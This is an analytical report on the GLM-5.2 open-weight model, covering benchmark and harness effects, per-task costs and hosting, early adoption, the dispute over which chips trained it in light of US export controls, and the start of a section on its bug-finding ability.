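On Terminal-Bench 2.1, whether GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.8 scores higher depends on the harness, the software around the model. In Terminus-2, a plain open-source harness, Opus 4.8 leads by 85.0 to 81.0. In another row of Z.ai's table, labelled "Best Reported Harness", GLM-5.2 leads by 82.7 to 78.9. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so each lead amounts to three or four tasks.

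The second row is misleading. Its best reported scores must exclude Terminus-2, because it lists 78.9 for Opus 4.8 while the row above lists 85.0. The higher of each model's two scores is 85.0 for Opus 4.8, 84 for GPT-5.5 and 82.7 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai got its 82.7 in Claude Code after removing the time limits and doubling the harness's usual maximum answer length. *GLM-5.2-FP8* doesn't say whether Opus 4.8 had the same advantages.

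Artificial Analysis, which ran the test independently, scored GLM-5.2 at 78%. Scores for the same weights therefore range from 78% to 82.7%, a wider spread than either gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 works about as well in Anthropic's harness as in a neutral one, which is useful to developers who already use Claude Code and want to change only the model.

The harness also affects how many tokens an agent uses on long jobs. In SWE-Marathon, Opus 4.7 used a median of 4.4 million tokens per run in Terminus-2 and 21.9 million in Claude Code. Runs that used more tokens didn't pass more often. When Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each task by tokens used, the lowest fifth passed 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%.

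### What people preferred

GLM-5.2 looks strongest in rankings based on people's votes. At release, it led Opus 4.8 by 34 points in Code Arena's votes on web pages, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). With that lead, people would prefer its page about 55% of the time. The lead is real, but a developer might not notice it in a week of work.

Design Arena (2026), a similar site, ranked GLM-5.2 second for building games, with 1,368 points. It announced this as a rise of six places over GLM-5.1, but the difference was only 29 points, which means that voters would still have preferred the older model's game 46% of the time. Together with the jump from 1% to 13% on SWE-Marathon, this small gain suggests that the new training helped much more with long jobs than with the look of a finished page or game. Lambert reports that one Design Arena ranking even put GLM-5.2 ahead of Fable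 5, but adds that many designers don't think highly of the site.

Arena, which runs Code Arena, also ranks models as agents. Lambert writes that GLM-5.2 was the only open model in that ranking to compete with the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But it needed its maximum reasoning effort to match Opus 4.8 with reasoning turned off, so the ranking doesn't show that the two were equal at their best.

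People who vote on web pages and games built by models see what the program does on the screen. They usually can't tell whether it leaks passwords or whether another programmer could maintain the code. The tasks also start from scratch, while most professional work changes existing software. Automatic tests miss some of this too. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which experts set tasks in unfamiliar code and grade the work against detailed criteria, found that about one run in ten lost credit for breaking rules set by a project's maintainers. Four models that were within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE by November were 34.8 points apart on this test.

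### Trying it by hand

Most of the praise from programmers came after short trials, such as Velloso's single day with the model. These accounts are good evidence that GLM-5.2 follows instructions and uses tools well enough to be pleasant to work with, but they provide little evidence about whether it can finish a ten-hour job alone.

Willison asked the model for two drawings, which it has to write as code. He called the first, a pelican on a bicycle, "very impressive". Its wheels and pedals turned, although the bird's feet came off the pedals. He called the second, an opossum on an electric scooter, "just bad", and it was clearly worse than GLM-5.1's. Two drawings are too few to rank models, but they show that a model that is better overall may do worse on a particular request.

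The image-input failure that stopped Lambert's session in Claude Code is more serious for unattended work. It was a minor annoyance, as he called it, while he was at the keyboard. An unattended agent that hits the same error stops until someone clears its context, which removes its record of the job. A harness could avoid the error by never sending images, but the agent then could not check a web page by looking at it.

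Another complaint is that GLM-5.2 is slow. Whitford kept Opus 4.8 as his main model partly because it was faster. The difference was probably not just because GLM-5.2 wrote more. On DeepSWE, it took slightly more steps per task than Opus 4.8 (129 compared with 120) but produced far fewer tokens (78,000 compared with 135,000). The host's speed may have mattered more, in which case another provider could be faster.

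### Was it the first open model fit for daily work?

No published test compares GLM-5.2 directly with Opus 4.5 on long jobs, but there are results for Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6. In CodeSOTA's table, Opus 4.6 has a FrontierSWE dominance of 61%. GLM-5.2 had 74.4% in a separate table, apparently against stronger competition, since other models scored lower there. GLM-5.2 also scored well above the best agent that the PostTrainBench team had tested by March, when Opus 4.6 was already available. On PortBench, however, it scored significantly below Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 had probably reached the level of Opus 4.5 for open-ended agent work, though perhaps not for work that requires copying existing behaviour exactly.

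The claim that GLM-5.2 ranks first among open models is also fairly well supported. On DeepSWE, the closest open rival was Kimi K2.7 Code with 31%, 13 points behind GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 8% in Z.ai's table. Vals AI's *GLM 5.2 is the new open-weight SOTA on the Vals Index* (2026) ranked it first among open models and fifth overall. One conflicting result comes from the website aibestat, which gave GLM-5.2 87 out of 100 on a practical coding test, the same as versions of Kimi K2.6 and K2.7. GLM-5.1 scored 46 on that test, and the best closed models scored 94 to 97. DeepSWE deserves more weight because it has 113 tasks and states its margins of error, but some users may have found an earlier Kimi model good enough.

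How useful GLM-5.2 is for daily work depends on how closely someone supervises it. A developer who gives it ten tasks like those in DeepSWE can expect four or five to pass, and has to find out which. That is useful if the developer runs the tests, rejects bad changes and has the agent try again, which is roughly how most of the people who praised the model worked. For building a whole program overnight, the best evidence is SWE-Marathon, where GLM-5.2 failed 87% of the time. Opus 4.8, one of the best closed models on sale in June 2026, failed 74% of the time on the same jobs, so paying for it would not have made such work dependable either.

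## What it costs to run and who adopted it

Z.ai charged the same for GLM-5.2 as for GLM-5.1. The table shows list prices per million tokens in June 2026. The figures for the two Claude models come from Tom's Hardware.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 |

GLM-5.2 is much cheaper than either Claude model but expensive for an open-weight one. Large open-weight models cost an average of $0.42 for input and $1.25 for output, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Developers can also subscribe to the GLM Coding Plan, which costs $12.60 to $112 a month according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

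### What a task costs

The price of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Artificial Analysis measured this for the tasks in its Intelligence Index.

| Model | Index score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | 43,000 | $0.46 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43 | 35,000 | $0.31 |
| GLM-5.1 | 40 | 26,000 | $0.25 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 44 | 24,000 | $0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | 37,000 | $0.05 |

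A task cost nearly twice as much with GLM-5.2 as with GLM-5.1, although the price per token was the same. Part of the increase came from longer output. GLM-5.2's 43,000 output tokens cost about $0.19, compared with $0.11 for GLM-5.1's 26,000. The other $0.13 or so of the increase must come from input. GLM-5.2 probably took more steps in the agent tasks, and the harness resends the earlier text at every step.

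DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote almost as many tokens as GLM-5.2, so it cost a ninth as much per task mostly because its prices are lower. Artificial Analysis pointed out that no model that scored as high as GLM-5.2 cost less per task. But the last seven points of that score were expensive. CAISI found no clear difference between the two models outside cybersecurity, so someone whose work resembles CAISI's tests in other areas would have little reason to pay nine times as much for GLM-5.2.

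In long coding jobs, the price that matters most is the $0.26 per million tokens that Z.ai charges for cached input. This is text that its servers have already processed in an earlier step. The median SWE-Marathon run used 7.6 million tokens, of which the models wrote about 0.5%. With GLM-5.2, the output would cost $0.17, and the input would cost $10.59 if all of it were new or $1.97 if all of it were cached. Vercel's *GLM 5.2*, a page that compares companies selling access to the model, lists cache rates for five hosts. The share of input that comes from the cache ranges from 81% to 99%, which would bring the cost of the whole job to between $2.20 and $3.80. Since GLM-5.2 passed 13% of its runs, each success would cost roughly $17 to $29. Finding out which runs succeeded would also take time.

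GLM-5.2 can be cheaper than Opus 4.8 by more than the difference in token prices, because it can use fewer tokens. On DeepSWE, GLM-5.2 wrote 78,000 output tokens per task, which cost $0.34, while Opus 4.8 wrote 135,000, which cost $3.38. That is a tenfold difference, although Opus 4.8's price per output token is less than six times as high. Opus 4.8 solved more of the tasks, which narrows the gap to about $0.78 of output per solved task for GLM-5.2 and $5.72 for Opus 4.8.

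The most quoted cost comparison comes from AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' private test of business projects. The agent has to work through thousands of scattered pieces of information, as it might in a project lasting several weeks. Tom's Hardware reported that Fable 5 scored 1,587 at an average cost of $31 per task, while GLM-5.2 scored 1,266 at $2.40. This thirteenfold gap is wider than the gap in either list price, so Fable 5 probably used more tokens too.

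If these Elo scores work like the others, a 321-point lead means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 86% of the time. GLM-5.2 saves $28.60 per task, which pays for just under half an hour of extra corrections by an employee who costs $60 an hour. That is not much time for a project that would take a person weeks. The cheaper model is easier to justify for a rough draft that someone will rewrite anyway.

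### Differences between hosts

Because the license lets anyone sell access to GLM-5.2, its price and speed vary by host. At launch, Artificial Analysis named eight hosts besides Z.ai, including Fireworks, Baseten and DeepInfra. By November, Vercel listed 16 in all, nine of which charged the same price Z.ai had charged in June. DeepInfra was the cheapest, at $0.56 for input and $1.80 for output after a discount. Another host charged $0.19 for input but $8 for output, which is still cheaper than Z.ai for an agent whose input far exceeds its output.

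Hosts ran GLM-5.2 at speeds from 40 to 274 tokens per second. An average Intelligence Index task uses 43,000 tokens, which would take 18 minutes on the slowest host and less than three on the fastest, so users who found the model slow may have had a slow host. Vercel also sells a faster service with the same weights, *GLM 5.2 Fast*, starting at $2.10 for input and $6.60 for output, 50% more than Z.ai's standard price.

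However, the hosts differ in the number format and context window they offer. DeepInfra and three others run the model in a 4-bit format, which uses half the memory of the FP8 version that CAISI tested. Eleven hosts don't state their format. Three hosts, including the fastest, limit the context window to about 260,000 tokens, barely more than GLM-5.1 had. A team that chose GLM-5.2 for its test scores or its million-token window should check both details before choosing a host by price.

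### When owning or renting a server pays

A company that wants to run the FP8 version itself needs something like the server with eight H200 processors described earlier. The software is free, and SemiAnalysis lists several programs that can serve the model, including some that run on Huawei's chips. The company pays for the server even when it is idle, so the cost per task depends on how heavily the server is used.

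At an assumed rent of $24 an hour, or $3 per processor, the server would cost about $17,300 for a 30-day month. The same money would buy about 37,600 Intelligence Index tasks from Z.ai at $0.46 each. To match that, the server would have to generate about 620 tokens per second day and night, or about 2,300 per second during working hours if the company's programmers used it only 45 hours a week. At DeepInfra's prices, the break-even point is about two and a half times as high.

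A server can reach such totals only by handling many requests at once, and each request needs memory for its context. The free memory in this server would hold perhaps 30 or 40 requests of 100,000 tokens each. Tom's Hardware also warns that output slows sharply once the context exceeds tens of thousands of tokens. Renting a server is therefore likely to save money only for a company that uses it heavily around the clock. Hosting companies can keep a server that busy by combining many customers' requests. Most others would run GLM-5.2 themselves to control their data and protect against being cut off.

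Running the model on a desktop computer saves even less. Unsloth's smallest version generated 21.6 tokens per second on a Mac Studio. At that rate, it would produce 56 million tokens in a month of continuous use. Z.ai would charge about $250 for that many tokens from the full model.

### The first weeks of use

The best data on early adoption come from Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that passes requests from companies' programs to the AI models they choose. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2's daily token volume grew about fiftyfold between 16 June and the end of the month. Its rank is more informative than this growth, because launch-day use is a very low starting point. In the last week of June, GLM-5.2 was 11th among all models on the gateway by tokens, and it reached seventh on single days.

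Much of this was probably trial use. Harpreet Arora of Vercel told CNBC that token volume grew about 27-fold in the first full week and the number of customers about 80-fold (reported in Quartz, 2026), so tokens per customer fell by about two-thirds. That would happen if a few teams started with real work and many others then joined to try a few prompts. Arora also said that no other model Vercel had tracked in 2026 had spread as fast.

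Developers could try GLM-5.2 with very little effort because Vercel accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A developer can point a tool built for Claude at GLM-5.2 by changing a web address and the model name. They can switch away just as easily, which is one reason to distrust early adoption figures.

July's data are better evidence of real use. From April to June, open-weight models' share of tokens on the gateway rose from 11% to 29%, but their share of spending stayed below 4%. In July, their share of spending more than doubled to 8.6%, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Z.ai and Moonshot AI accounted for more than 90% of that growth. Moonshot's share quadrupled to 2.3%, so Z.ai's must have risen by more than two percentage points. Customers were paying for GLM-5.2 at least a month after its release,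 and they paid more than eleven times as much per token for it as for DeepSeek's models.

Vercel's spending figures are based on list prices, which may not be what customers paid. They also include only models served by their own developers, which excludes anyone who used GLM-5.2 through Fireworks or DeepInfra, so they probably understate its use.

On OpenRouter, the larger marketplace, Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* put Z.ai at about 570 billion tokens a day with GLM-5.2, compared with 3 trillion for DeepSeek. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) listed Z.ai among the five companies with the most-used models there in mid-July. The shift toward Chinese models was already under way when GLM-5.2 came out. Quartz reported that US companies on OpenRouter had sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week since early February,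 four months before the release.

Companies that use OpenRouter or Vercel's gateway already choose among several suppliers, so they are more likely than most to switch. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports figures for a broader group, from the payments company Ramp. Among Ramp's customers that spent money on AI, the share paying for a platform that serves open models rose from 4.5% in January to a still low 6.1% in July.

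### Coinbase and the other named companies

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was the best-known Western company to adopt GLM-5.2. The Decoder's *Coinbase joins the rush to Chinese AI models* reported that Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, had moved the company to cheap Chinese models and halved its AI bill while its token use kept growing.

Econdash's *Coinbase's CEO outlined 5 strategies to keep AI spend low* quotes Armstrong as writing, more cautiously, that Coinbase was "experimenting with" open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7, as defaults. Engineers get the default model unless they pick another, and Coinbase still encouraged them to choose the right model for each task. Trivium China's *US tech firms is cost-optimizing AI spend with Chinese models* (2026) dates his post to 26 June, ten days after Z.ai released the weights. GLM-5.2 can't have been responsible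 for much of a 50% saving by then, and changing the default was only one of the five measures Armstrong described.

Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with 25 employees, had a stronger reason to switch. Its monthly bill for AI models exceeded its payroll, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026). In June it changed its default from Claude to DeepSeek V4, and it says its costs fell by about 95% with no drop in the share of successful calls. Lindy and Coinbase are often mentioned as part of the same trend, but Lindy's switch also illustrates a pricing problem for GLM-5.2, because a company that mainly wants to cut costs can go to DeepSeek instead. The Decoder reported that the data company Snowflake was also testing Chinese models, but didn't say which.

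### After Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

By the end of July, two weeks after its launch, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked eighth on Vercel's gateway. It didn't immediately displace GLM-5.2, since Moonshot's and Z.ai's shares of spending both rose that month. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) gives a July top five for OpenRouter that includes models from Moonshot and Alibaba but none from Z.ai, which had been in Axios' list. Either GLM-5.2 had dropped out by late July, or the two rankings cover different weeks in which it was close to the cutoff.

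By autumn, Z.ai's users had largely moved to newer models. In late August the company released GLM-5.3-Flash at $0.15 for input and $0.50 for output, about a ninth of GLM-5.2's prices. In the week of 5 to 11 October, GLM-5.3-Flash was the second most-used model on OpenRouter, with 12.2 trillion tokens (Chu, 2026, *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*). That is about three times the weekly volume Sacra had estimated for Z.ai with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was no longer in the top five.

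GLM-5.3 also gave people a reason to switch from GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis reports that on Z.ai's private coding test, GLM-5.2 solved 23.4% of tasks using 96,000 output tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 solved 31.4% using about 50,000. That is roughly 410,000 tokens per solved task for GLM-5.2 and 160,000 for GLM-5.3.

Such quick turnover is normal in this market. In July, models added to Vercel's gateway within the previous six months handled 81% of its tokens. Three in four teams with substantial use in both June and July moved at least a tenth of their work to different models. GLM-5.2's decline is therefore not a sign that its users were disappointed. But its popularity brought Z.ai lasting business only if those users went on to the company's next models, and the totals can't show whether the people using GLM-5.3-Flash in October had tried GLM-5.2 in June.

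### Effects on Anthropic and OpenAI

The summer's data don't show the leading American companies cutting prices or losing sales, as they should have if GLM-5.2 had put serious pressure on them. The average price that Vercel's customers paid per token for leading closed models rose by about 12% in June. In July the average price across Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% because customers chose cheaper models. Vercel calculates that it would have been flat if they had kept June's mix. OpenAI's average price per token fell by 42% that month because most of its new volume went to GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its GPT-5 family.

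Anthropic's share of spending on the gateway rose from 61% in June to 65% in July, the month when open-weight models made their largest gains. Total spending grew by 37%, so Anthropic's sales at list prices grew by about 46%. Anthropic received more than 80% of spending on coding agents, the market Z.ai had designed GLM-5.2 for. The combined share of the four largest American developers fell from 95% to 89%, but Google accounted for most of that decline, and the four developers' combined sales still grew by more than a quarter.

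The shutdown of Fable 5 doesn't seem to have driven customers away from Anthropic for long either. When the model returned on 1 July, its daily volume on the gateway went back almost exactly to its earlier level. Nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new to it, and Vercel concludes that the earlier customers had not returned. The figure doesn't establish that, because Fable 5 had been available for only four days in June, so most of the earlier teams could have come back and still been a small minority of July's users.

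Data from the autumn show a similar pattern. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) reports on companies' AI spending, based on a September survey of nearly 400 decision-makers in American businesses. According to its main figures, as given in 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026), Anthropic's share of companies' spending on access to language models rose from 40% to 55% in a year, and OpenAI's from 27% to 31%. Over the same year, open-weight models' share of tokens in American companies rose from 11% to 19%, but their share of spending fell from 6% to 4% because their prices had dropped by about two-thirds.

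Z.ai's GLM models received 11% of that open-weight spending, or less than half a per cent of the total. Moonshot's Kimi models received 61%. Menlo invests in Anthropic and has an interest in results like these, but Vercel's July data show the same pattern, with cheap models gaining tokens while most of the money still goes to Anthropic.

These figures can't show how much more Anthropic and OpenAI would have earned without open-weight competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI would otherwise have received part of the money that Coinbase and Lindy saved. But demand for the best closed models grew fast enough in the summer and autumn of 2026 to hide any loss.

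## Which chips trained the model, and what that says about export controls

Z.ai's technical report suggests that at least part of GLM-5.2's training ran on processors from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. Many articles reported instead that Z.ai had trained the model entirely on processors from the Chinese company Huawei, but that claim probably didn't come from Z.ai. If the articles are right, a company under US sanctions built the best open-weight model of June 2026 without American processors.

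### What the Entity List stops

Z.ai has been on the Entity List since 16 January 2025. The rule in the Federal Register (2025) lists ten companies in the group, then called Zhipu. The only reason it gives is that they "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It doesn't mention any particular project or customer. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

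Zhipu said it "strongly disagrees" with the decision (Report.az's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu strongly opposes inclusion*, 2025). It also said the listing would not significantly affect its business because it already had all the core technology it needed (Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*).

Anyone who wants to supply Z.ai with a product covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which the Commerce Department refuses by default. The requirement applies to exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries and transfers within China, so a Chinese distributor that already has Nvidia servers needs a licence to sell them to Z.ai. Other rules already restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to anyone in China, but the listing also covers weaker American chips that other Chinese companies could still buy.

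The listing doesn't take away chips that Z.ai already owned. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect could go ahead if they left before 18 February 2025. The rule covers transfers of goods and doesn't mention renting computing time from the owner of a data centre, the loophole that Anthropic wants closed. So if Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on Nvidia chips, that alone would not prove that anyone broke the law.

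### Training a model and running it

Developers need chips for three kinds of work. In pre-training, thousands of processors work on the same model for weeks and constantly exchange results, so they need fast connections and reliable software. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six operations per active parameter per token. For GLM-5, with 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens, that gives

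6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, can use different chips for different parts of the work. For example, one manufacturer's chips can run the model as it attempts tasks, while another's compute the updates to the model.

GLM-5.2 runs on Huawei's chips, but this doesn't show which chips trained it. A single server can handle inference, which means running the finished model for users, and engineers can adapt a model to a new chip after training.

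Most of the evidence about training chips concerns GLM-5, but it is also relevant to GLM-5.2. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.1* describes GLM-5.1 as a follow-up to GLM-5 on the same architecture, and Z.ai developed GLM-5.2 from GLM-5.1. But Z.ai could have used other hardware for the additional training.

### The case for Huawei chips

Z.ai trained GLM-Image, an image generator it launched on 14 January 2026, on Huawei's Ascend processors. Trivium China's *Zhipu debuts image model trained fully on Huawei chips* (2026) reports that the company used only Ascend chips and trained the model with MindSpore, Huawei's software for building and training models. *Refining Words in Pictures* identifies the machines as Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 and reports that Z.ai presented the model as proof that developers can do without Nvidia and AMD.

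Z.ai showed that it could train a model on Ascend chips when it trained GLM-Image, though that model is far smaller than GLM-5. It also publicized the achievement. GLM-5 came out four weeks later, and training it on Ascend would have been a much bigger success, so Z.ai would probably have announced that too.

There is some evidence of post-training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Tech Wire Asia reported that Z.ai said in 2025 it would fine-tune GLM models on Huawei's cloud with CANN, Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's CUDA software. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found that Z.ai is the only notable developer whose published training documents mention Ascend, though that finding could rest on GLM-Image alone. The study found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models, so a developer's failure to mention a chip is weak evidence either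 way.

The most direct support comes from two news reports. Tom's Hardware wrote in June that Z.ai "says" it trained the GLM-5 family on roughly 100,000 Ascend 910B processors with MindSpore, although the article also used the word "purportedly". Digital Today's *Z.ai unveils GLM-5.2 trained with only Huawei chips without Nvidia*, which cites the cryptocurrency site Decrypt, also attributes the claim to Z.ai. Neither article quotes a public statement by the company, which would be good evidence, and earlier coverage suggests that the claim started elsewhere.

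### Where the 100,000 chips came from

When Z.ai launched GLM-5 in February, Reuters reported, based on the company's press release, that it had developed the model "using domestically manufactured chips for inference". The phrase is confusing because inference means running a trained model, not developing one. Other coverage suggests it meant that GLM-5 could run on Chinese chips, though some readers thought those chips had trained it. The Decoder reported that GLM-5 runs on Nvidia's chips and on several Chinese makes, for which Z.ai claimed only "reasonable throughput". DIGITIMES reported that Z.ai called the model highly compatible with seven makes of Chinese chip.

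An unofficial website about the model, titled *GLM-5*, makes the claim about training. The site describes the release of the weights as still to come, although Z.ai published them at launch, so at least part of its text was probably written from rumours. It also wrongly lists 44 billion active parameters instead of 40 billion, as does a short news-feed item, *Zhipu AI Launches GLM-5*.

Other sites then cited one another. On 16 February, Machine Herald (2026) credited the training claim to two other sites, WinBuzzer and Digital Applied, and added "if confirmed independently". But the main points listed in Digital Applied (2026) mention only that Z.ai had confirmed inference on Ascend. Either the article has changed since, or Machine Herald misread it. A blog post on Hugging Face, *GLM-5*, credited the claim to Reuters, whose report doesn't contain it, and noted that Z.ai had not confirmed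 it. Another copy of the post replaces that warning with a remark about geopolitics.

The earliest dated use of the 100,000 figure that can be found is in *GLM-5*, an article on the website Intelligibberish dated 22 February. It repeats the incorrect figure of 44 billion active parameters, so it probably draws on the unofficial website or on the same source. The original source of the 100,000 figure is still unknown.

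After GLM-5.2 came out, TensorFeed applied the figure to the new model on the grounds that Z.ai "has not contradicted" it. The updated text of *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) states as fact that Z.ai trained GLM-5 entirely on Ascend 910B chips. These repetitions therefore add little to the evidence for the claim.

The figure of 100,000 processors is also suspiciously large. If each 910B sustained 100 trillion operations per second during training, 100,000 of them would finish GLM-5's pre-training in about eight days, while 8,000 would take about 100 days, a more usual length. Z.ai probably could not have bought 100,000 processors out of revenue, which was about 725 million yuan for all of 2025, or 7,250 yuan (roughly $1,000) per processor. It could have rented them, but then it would presumably have used some to relieve the shortage that made it restrict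 new subscriptions in February.

### What the technical report shows

The *GLM-5* report doesn't name the chips that trained the model or give the size of the cluster, and it never mentions MindSpore. It often refers to "GPUs" when describing training. That is the usual word for Nvidia's processors, but the report also uses it for Chinese chips, so the word doesn't show which kind trained the model.

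One of the fast token-selection routines that made the reinforcement learning collapse was written in CUDA, which doesn't run on Ascend, so Z.ai must have done at least some of the training runs on other chips, almost certainly Nvidia's. The slower replacement came from PyTorch, a widely used alternative to MindSpore. PyTorch can also run on Ascend with an add-on, so its use is evidence against the claim about MindSpore but not against the claim about Huawei's chips.

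The number formats also suggest that Z.ai didn't use Ascend chips to generate the model's attempts for reinforcement learning. Z.ai generated them in the FP8 format, while the Ascend versions described in the chapter on Chinese chips use 8-bit and 4-bit integers. If Z.ai had generated the attempts on Ascend, it would probably have used those integer formats.

That chapter covers only inference. Z.ai's engineers compressed the model to fit on a single Huawei server, combined 13 small operations into one to save time, and wrote special routines for sparse attention. None of this rules out training on Huawei's Ascend chips, because software for serving a model differs from software for training it. But the report describes work on seven makes of Chinese chip in such detail that, if one of them had trained the model, Z.ai would probably have mentioned it there.

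Z.ai did consider chips other than Nvidia's when it designed GLM-5. Each attention step in a model makes several comparisons in parallel, called heads. According to the report, DeepSeek had chosen its number of heads to suit Nvidia's H800, and that number was wrong for other hardware. Z.ai cut the number of heads by a third and made each one larger. This reduced the computation needed to generate text but not the computation needed for training, so it is evidence about which chips Z.ai expected the finished model to run on.

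No chip analyst seems to have published a finding about Z.ai's training cluster. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the research group Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them, at least for the next few years. It describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs, but thinks developers may accept the extra cost if they have no alternative.

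The claim that Z.ai used only Huawei chips and MindSpore is therefore probably false. Z.ai very likely used Nvidia chips for at least part of GLM-5's reinforcement learning. It probably used them for pre-training too, but the evidence for that is weaker, and it may have used both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

### What it would mean if the claim were true

Tom's Hardware took the claim as evidence that the controls had "evidently failed". If Z.ai did pre-train GLM-5 on Huawei chips, then a Chinese company doesn't need American chips to build a model close to the best. That would also weaken Anthropic's explanation of how Chinese companies have kept up.

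But the main argument for the controls is about quantity. Tom's Hardware cites a report by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 60% of the inference performance of Nvidia's H100. The 910C is faster than the older 910B, while Nvidia already sells chips much faster than the H100. The report projects that the best American chips could be more than 17 times as powerful as Huawei's best as early as 2027.

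A developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, but that takes more electricity and more connections between processors. Huawei would also have to make enough chips, and its output is a small fraction of Nvidia's, according to an estimate Anthropic cites. One successful training run doesn't rule out a severe shortage, because developers also need chips for experiments, failed runs and the next model, and chips being used for training can't serve paying users.

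Even a model trained only on Ascend 910Bs might have relied on foreign-made chips. TensorFeed wrote that SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, had made GLM-5.2's processors and that the model's "entire production pipeline" lay beyond the reach of export controls. But BusinessWorld reported that a chip the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese company, had illegally ended up in a Huawei AI processor, and that processor was the 910B. The Commerce Department listed Sophgo on the same day as Z.ai. If Z.ai's processors contained such chips, its success would partly reflect poor enforcement in the past, and Huawei could not count on getting more of the chips.

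The stronger objection to the controls is that they may help Chinese chips improve in the long run, whichever chips trained GLM-5.2. Reuters noted that Beijing encourages companies to use Chinese chips as Washington tightens its restrictions. When companies like Z.ai write and test software for Ascend, they help to fix the weakness that Epoch AI describes. Z.ai has since built inference software for GLM-5.3-Flash, the cheap model it released in August, that assigns different stages of the work to separate groups of processors. Z.ai says this tripled performance on Chinese chips and made them as efficient as mainstream Nvidia ones, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Zhipu AI shares jump*. The company didn't name the chips' makers. If its figures are right, the controls now do less to limit how many users it can serve.

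### What it would mean if Z.ai used Nvidia chips

If Z.ai trained the model on Nvidia chips, what that says about export controls depends on how it got them. If it bought them before the January 2025 listing, the controls would work with a delay, and Z.ai would fall further behind as those chips aged and American companies bought newer ones. If it rented them in a data centre abroad, the rules have a gap that better policing of sales would not close. If it bought them through a middleman after the listing, someone probably broke the law and officials failed to stop it. No public evidence shows which of these happened.

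About 2,000 Nvidia H100s could have pre-trained GLM-5 in about 100 days if each sustained 400 trillion operations per second. At $3 per processor-hour, the rate assumed earlier for a rented server, that would cost about $14 million. Experiments, failed attempts and reinforcement learning would raise the real total. Even so, a cluster of a few thousand chips is small by the industry's standards, and inspectors could easily miss it or mistake it for an ordinary cloud business.

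Export controls are therefore better suited to limiting China's total computing power than to preventing one company from training one good model. This makes GLM-5.2 a poor test of the controls, whichever chips Z.ai used. A fair test would compare what Chinese companies achieve with what they could have achieved if they had been free to buy chips, but nobody can observe the latter. If Z.ai also trained the model on Claude's answers, as some critics suspect, GLM-5.2 is even weaker evidence of what the company can do with its chips.

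The February shortage is the most direct sign that a lack of chips cost Z.ai revenue, since the company turned away people who wanted to pay. It doesn't prove that export controls were responsible. Demand for coding agents was growing quickly everywhere, and a company whose subscriptions suddenly become popular can run out of computing power even if it can buy any chip it wants.

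## Whether the model makes cyber and biological misuse easier

In late June 2026, several outlets reported that GLM-5.2 had caught up with Anthropic's Mythos at finding bugs. Asokan (2026), in *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos*, relayed this claim from a Wall Street Journal report of 26 June. SecureWorld's *Alert* concluded that the model, which was free to download, now performed "in the same range as the system" that the US government had spent two weeks deciding how to restrict.

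If GLM-5.2 had really matched Mythos, its free release in June would have ended defenders' head start over attackers after little more than two months. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, in April. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published, it was the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner doesn't want, such as run an attacker's commands. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

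### What Semgrep and Graphistry measured

A day before the Journal's report, Axios published *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), which cited tests by the security companies Semgrep and Graphistry.

Semgrep tested how well models find one type of flaw, the insecure direct object reference. An online shop has this flaw if a customer can open someone else's invoice because the program never checks whose invoice it is. In Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), GLM-5.2 had an F1 score of 39% and Claude Code had 32%. The F1 score counts both missed flaws and false alarms:

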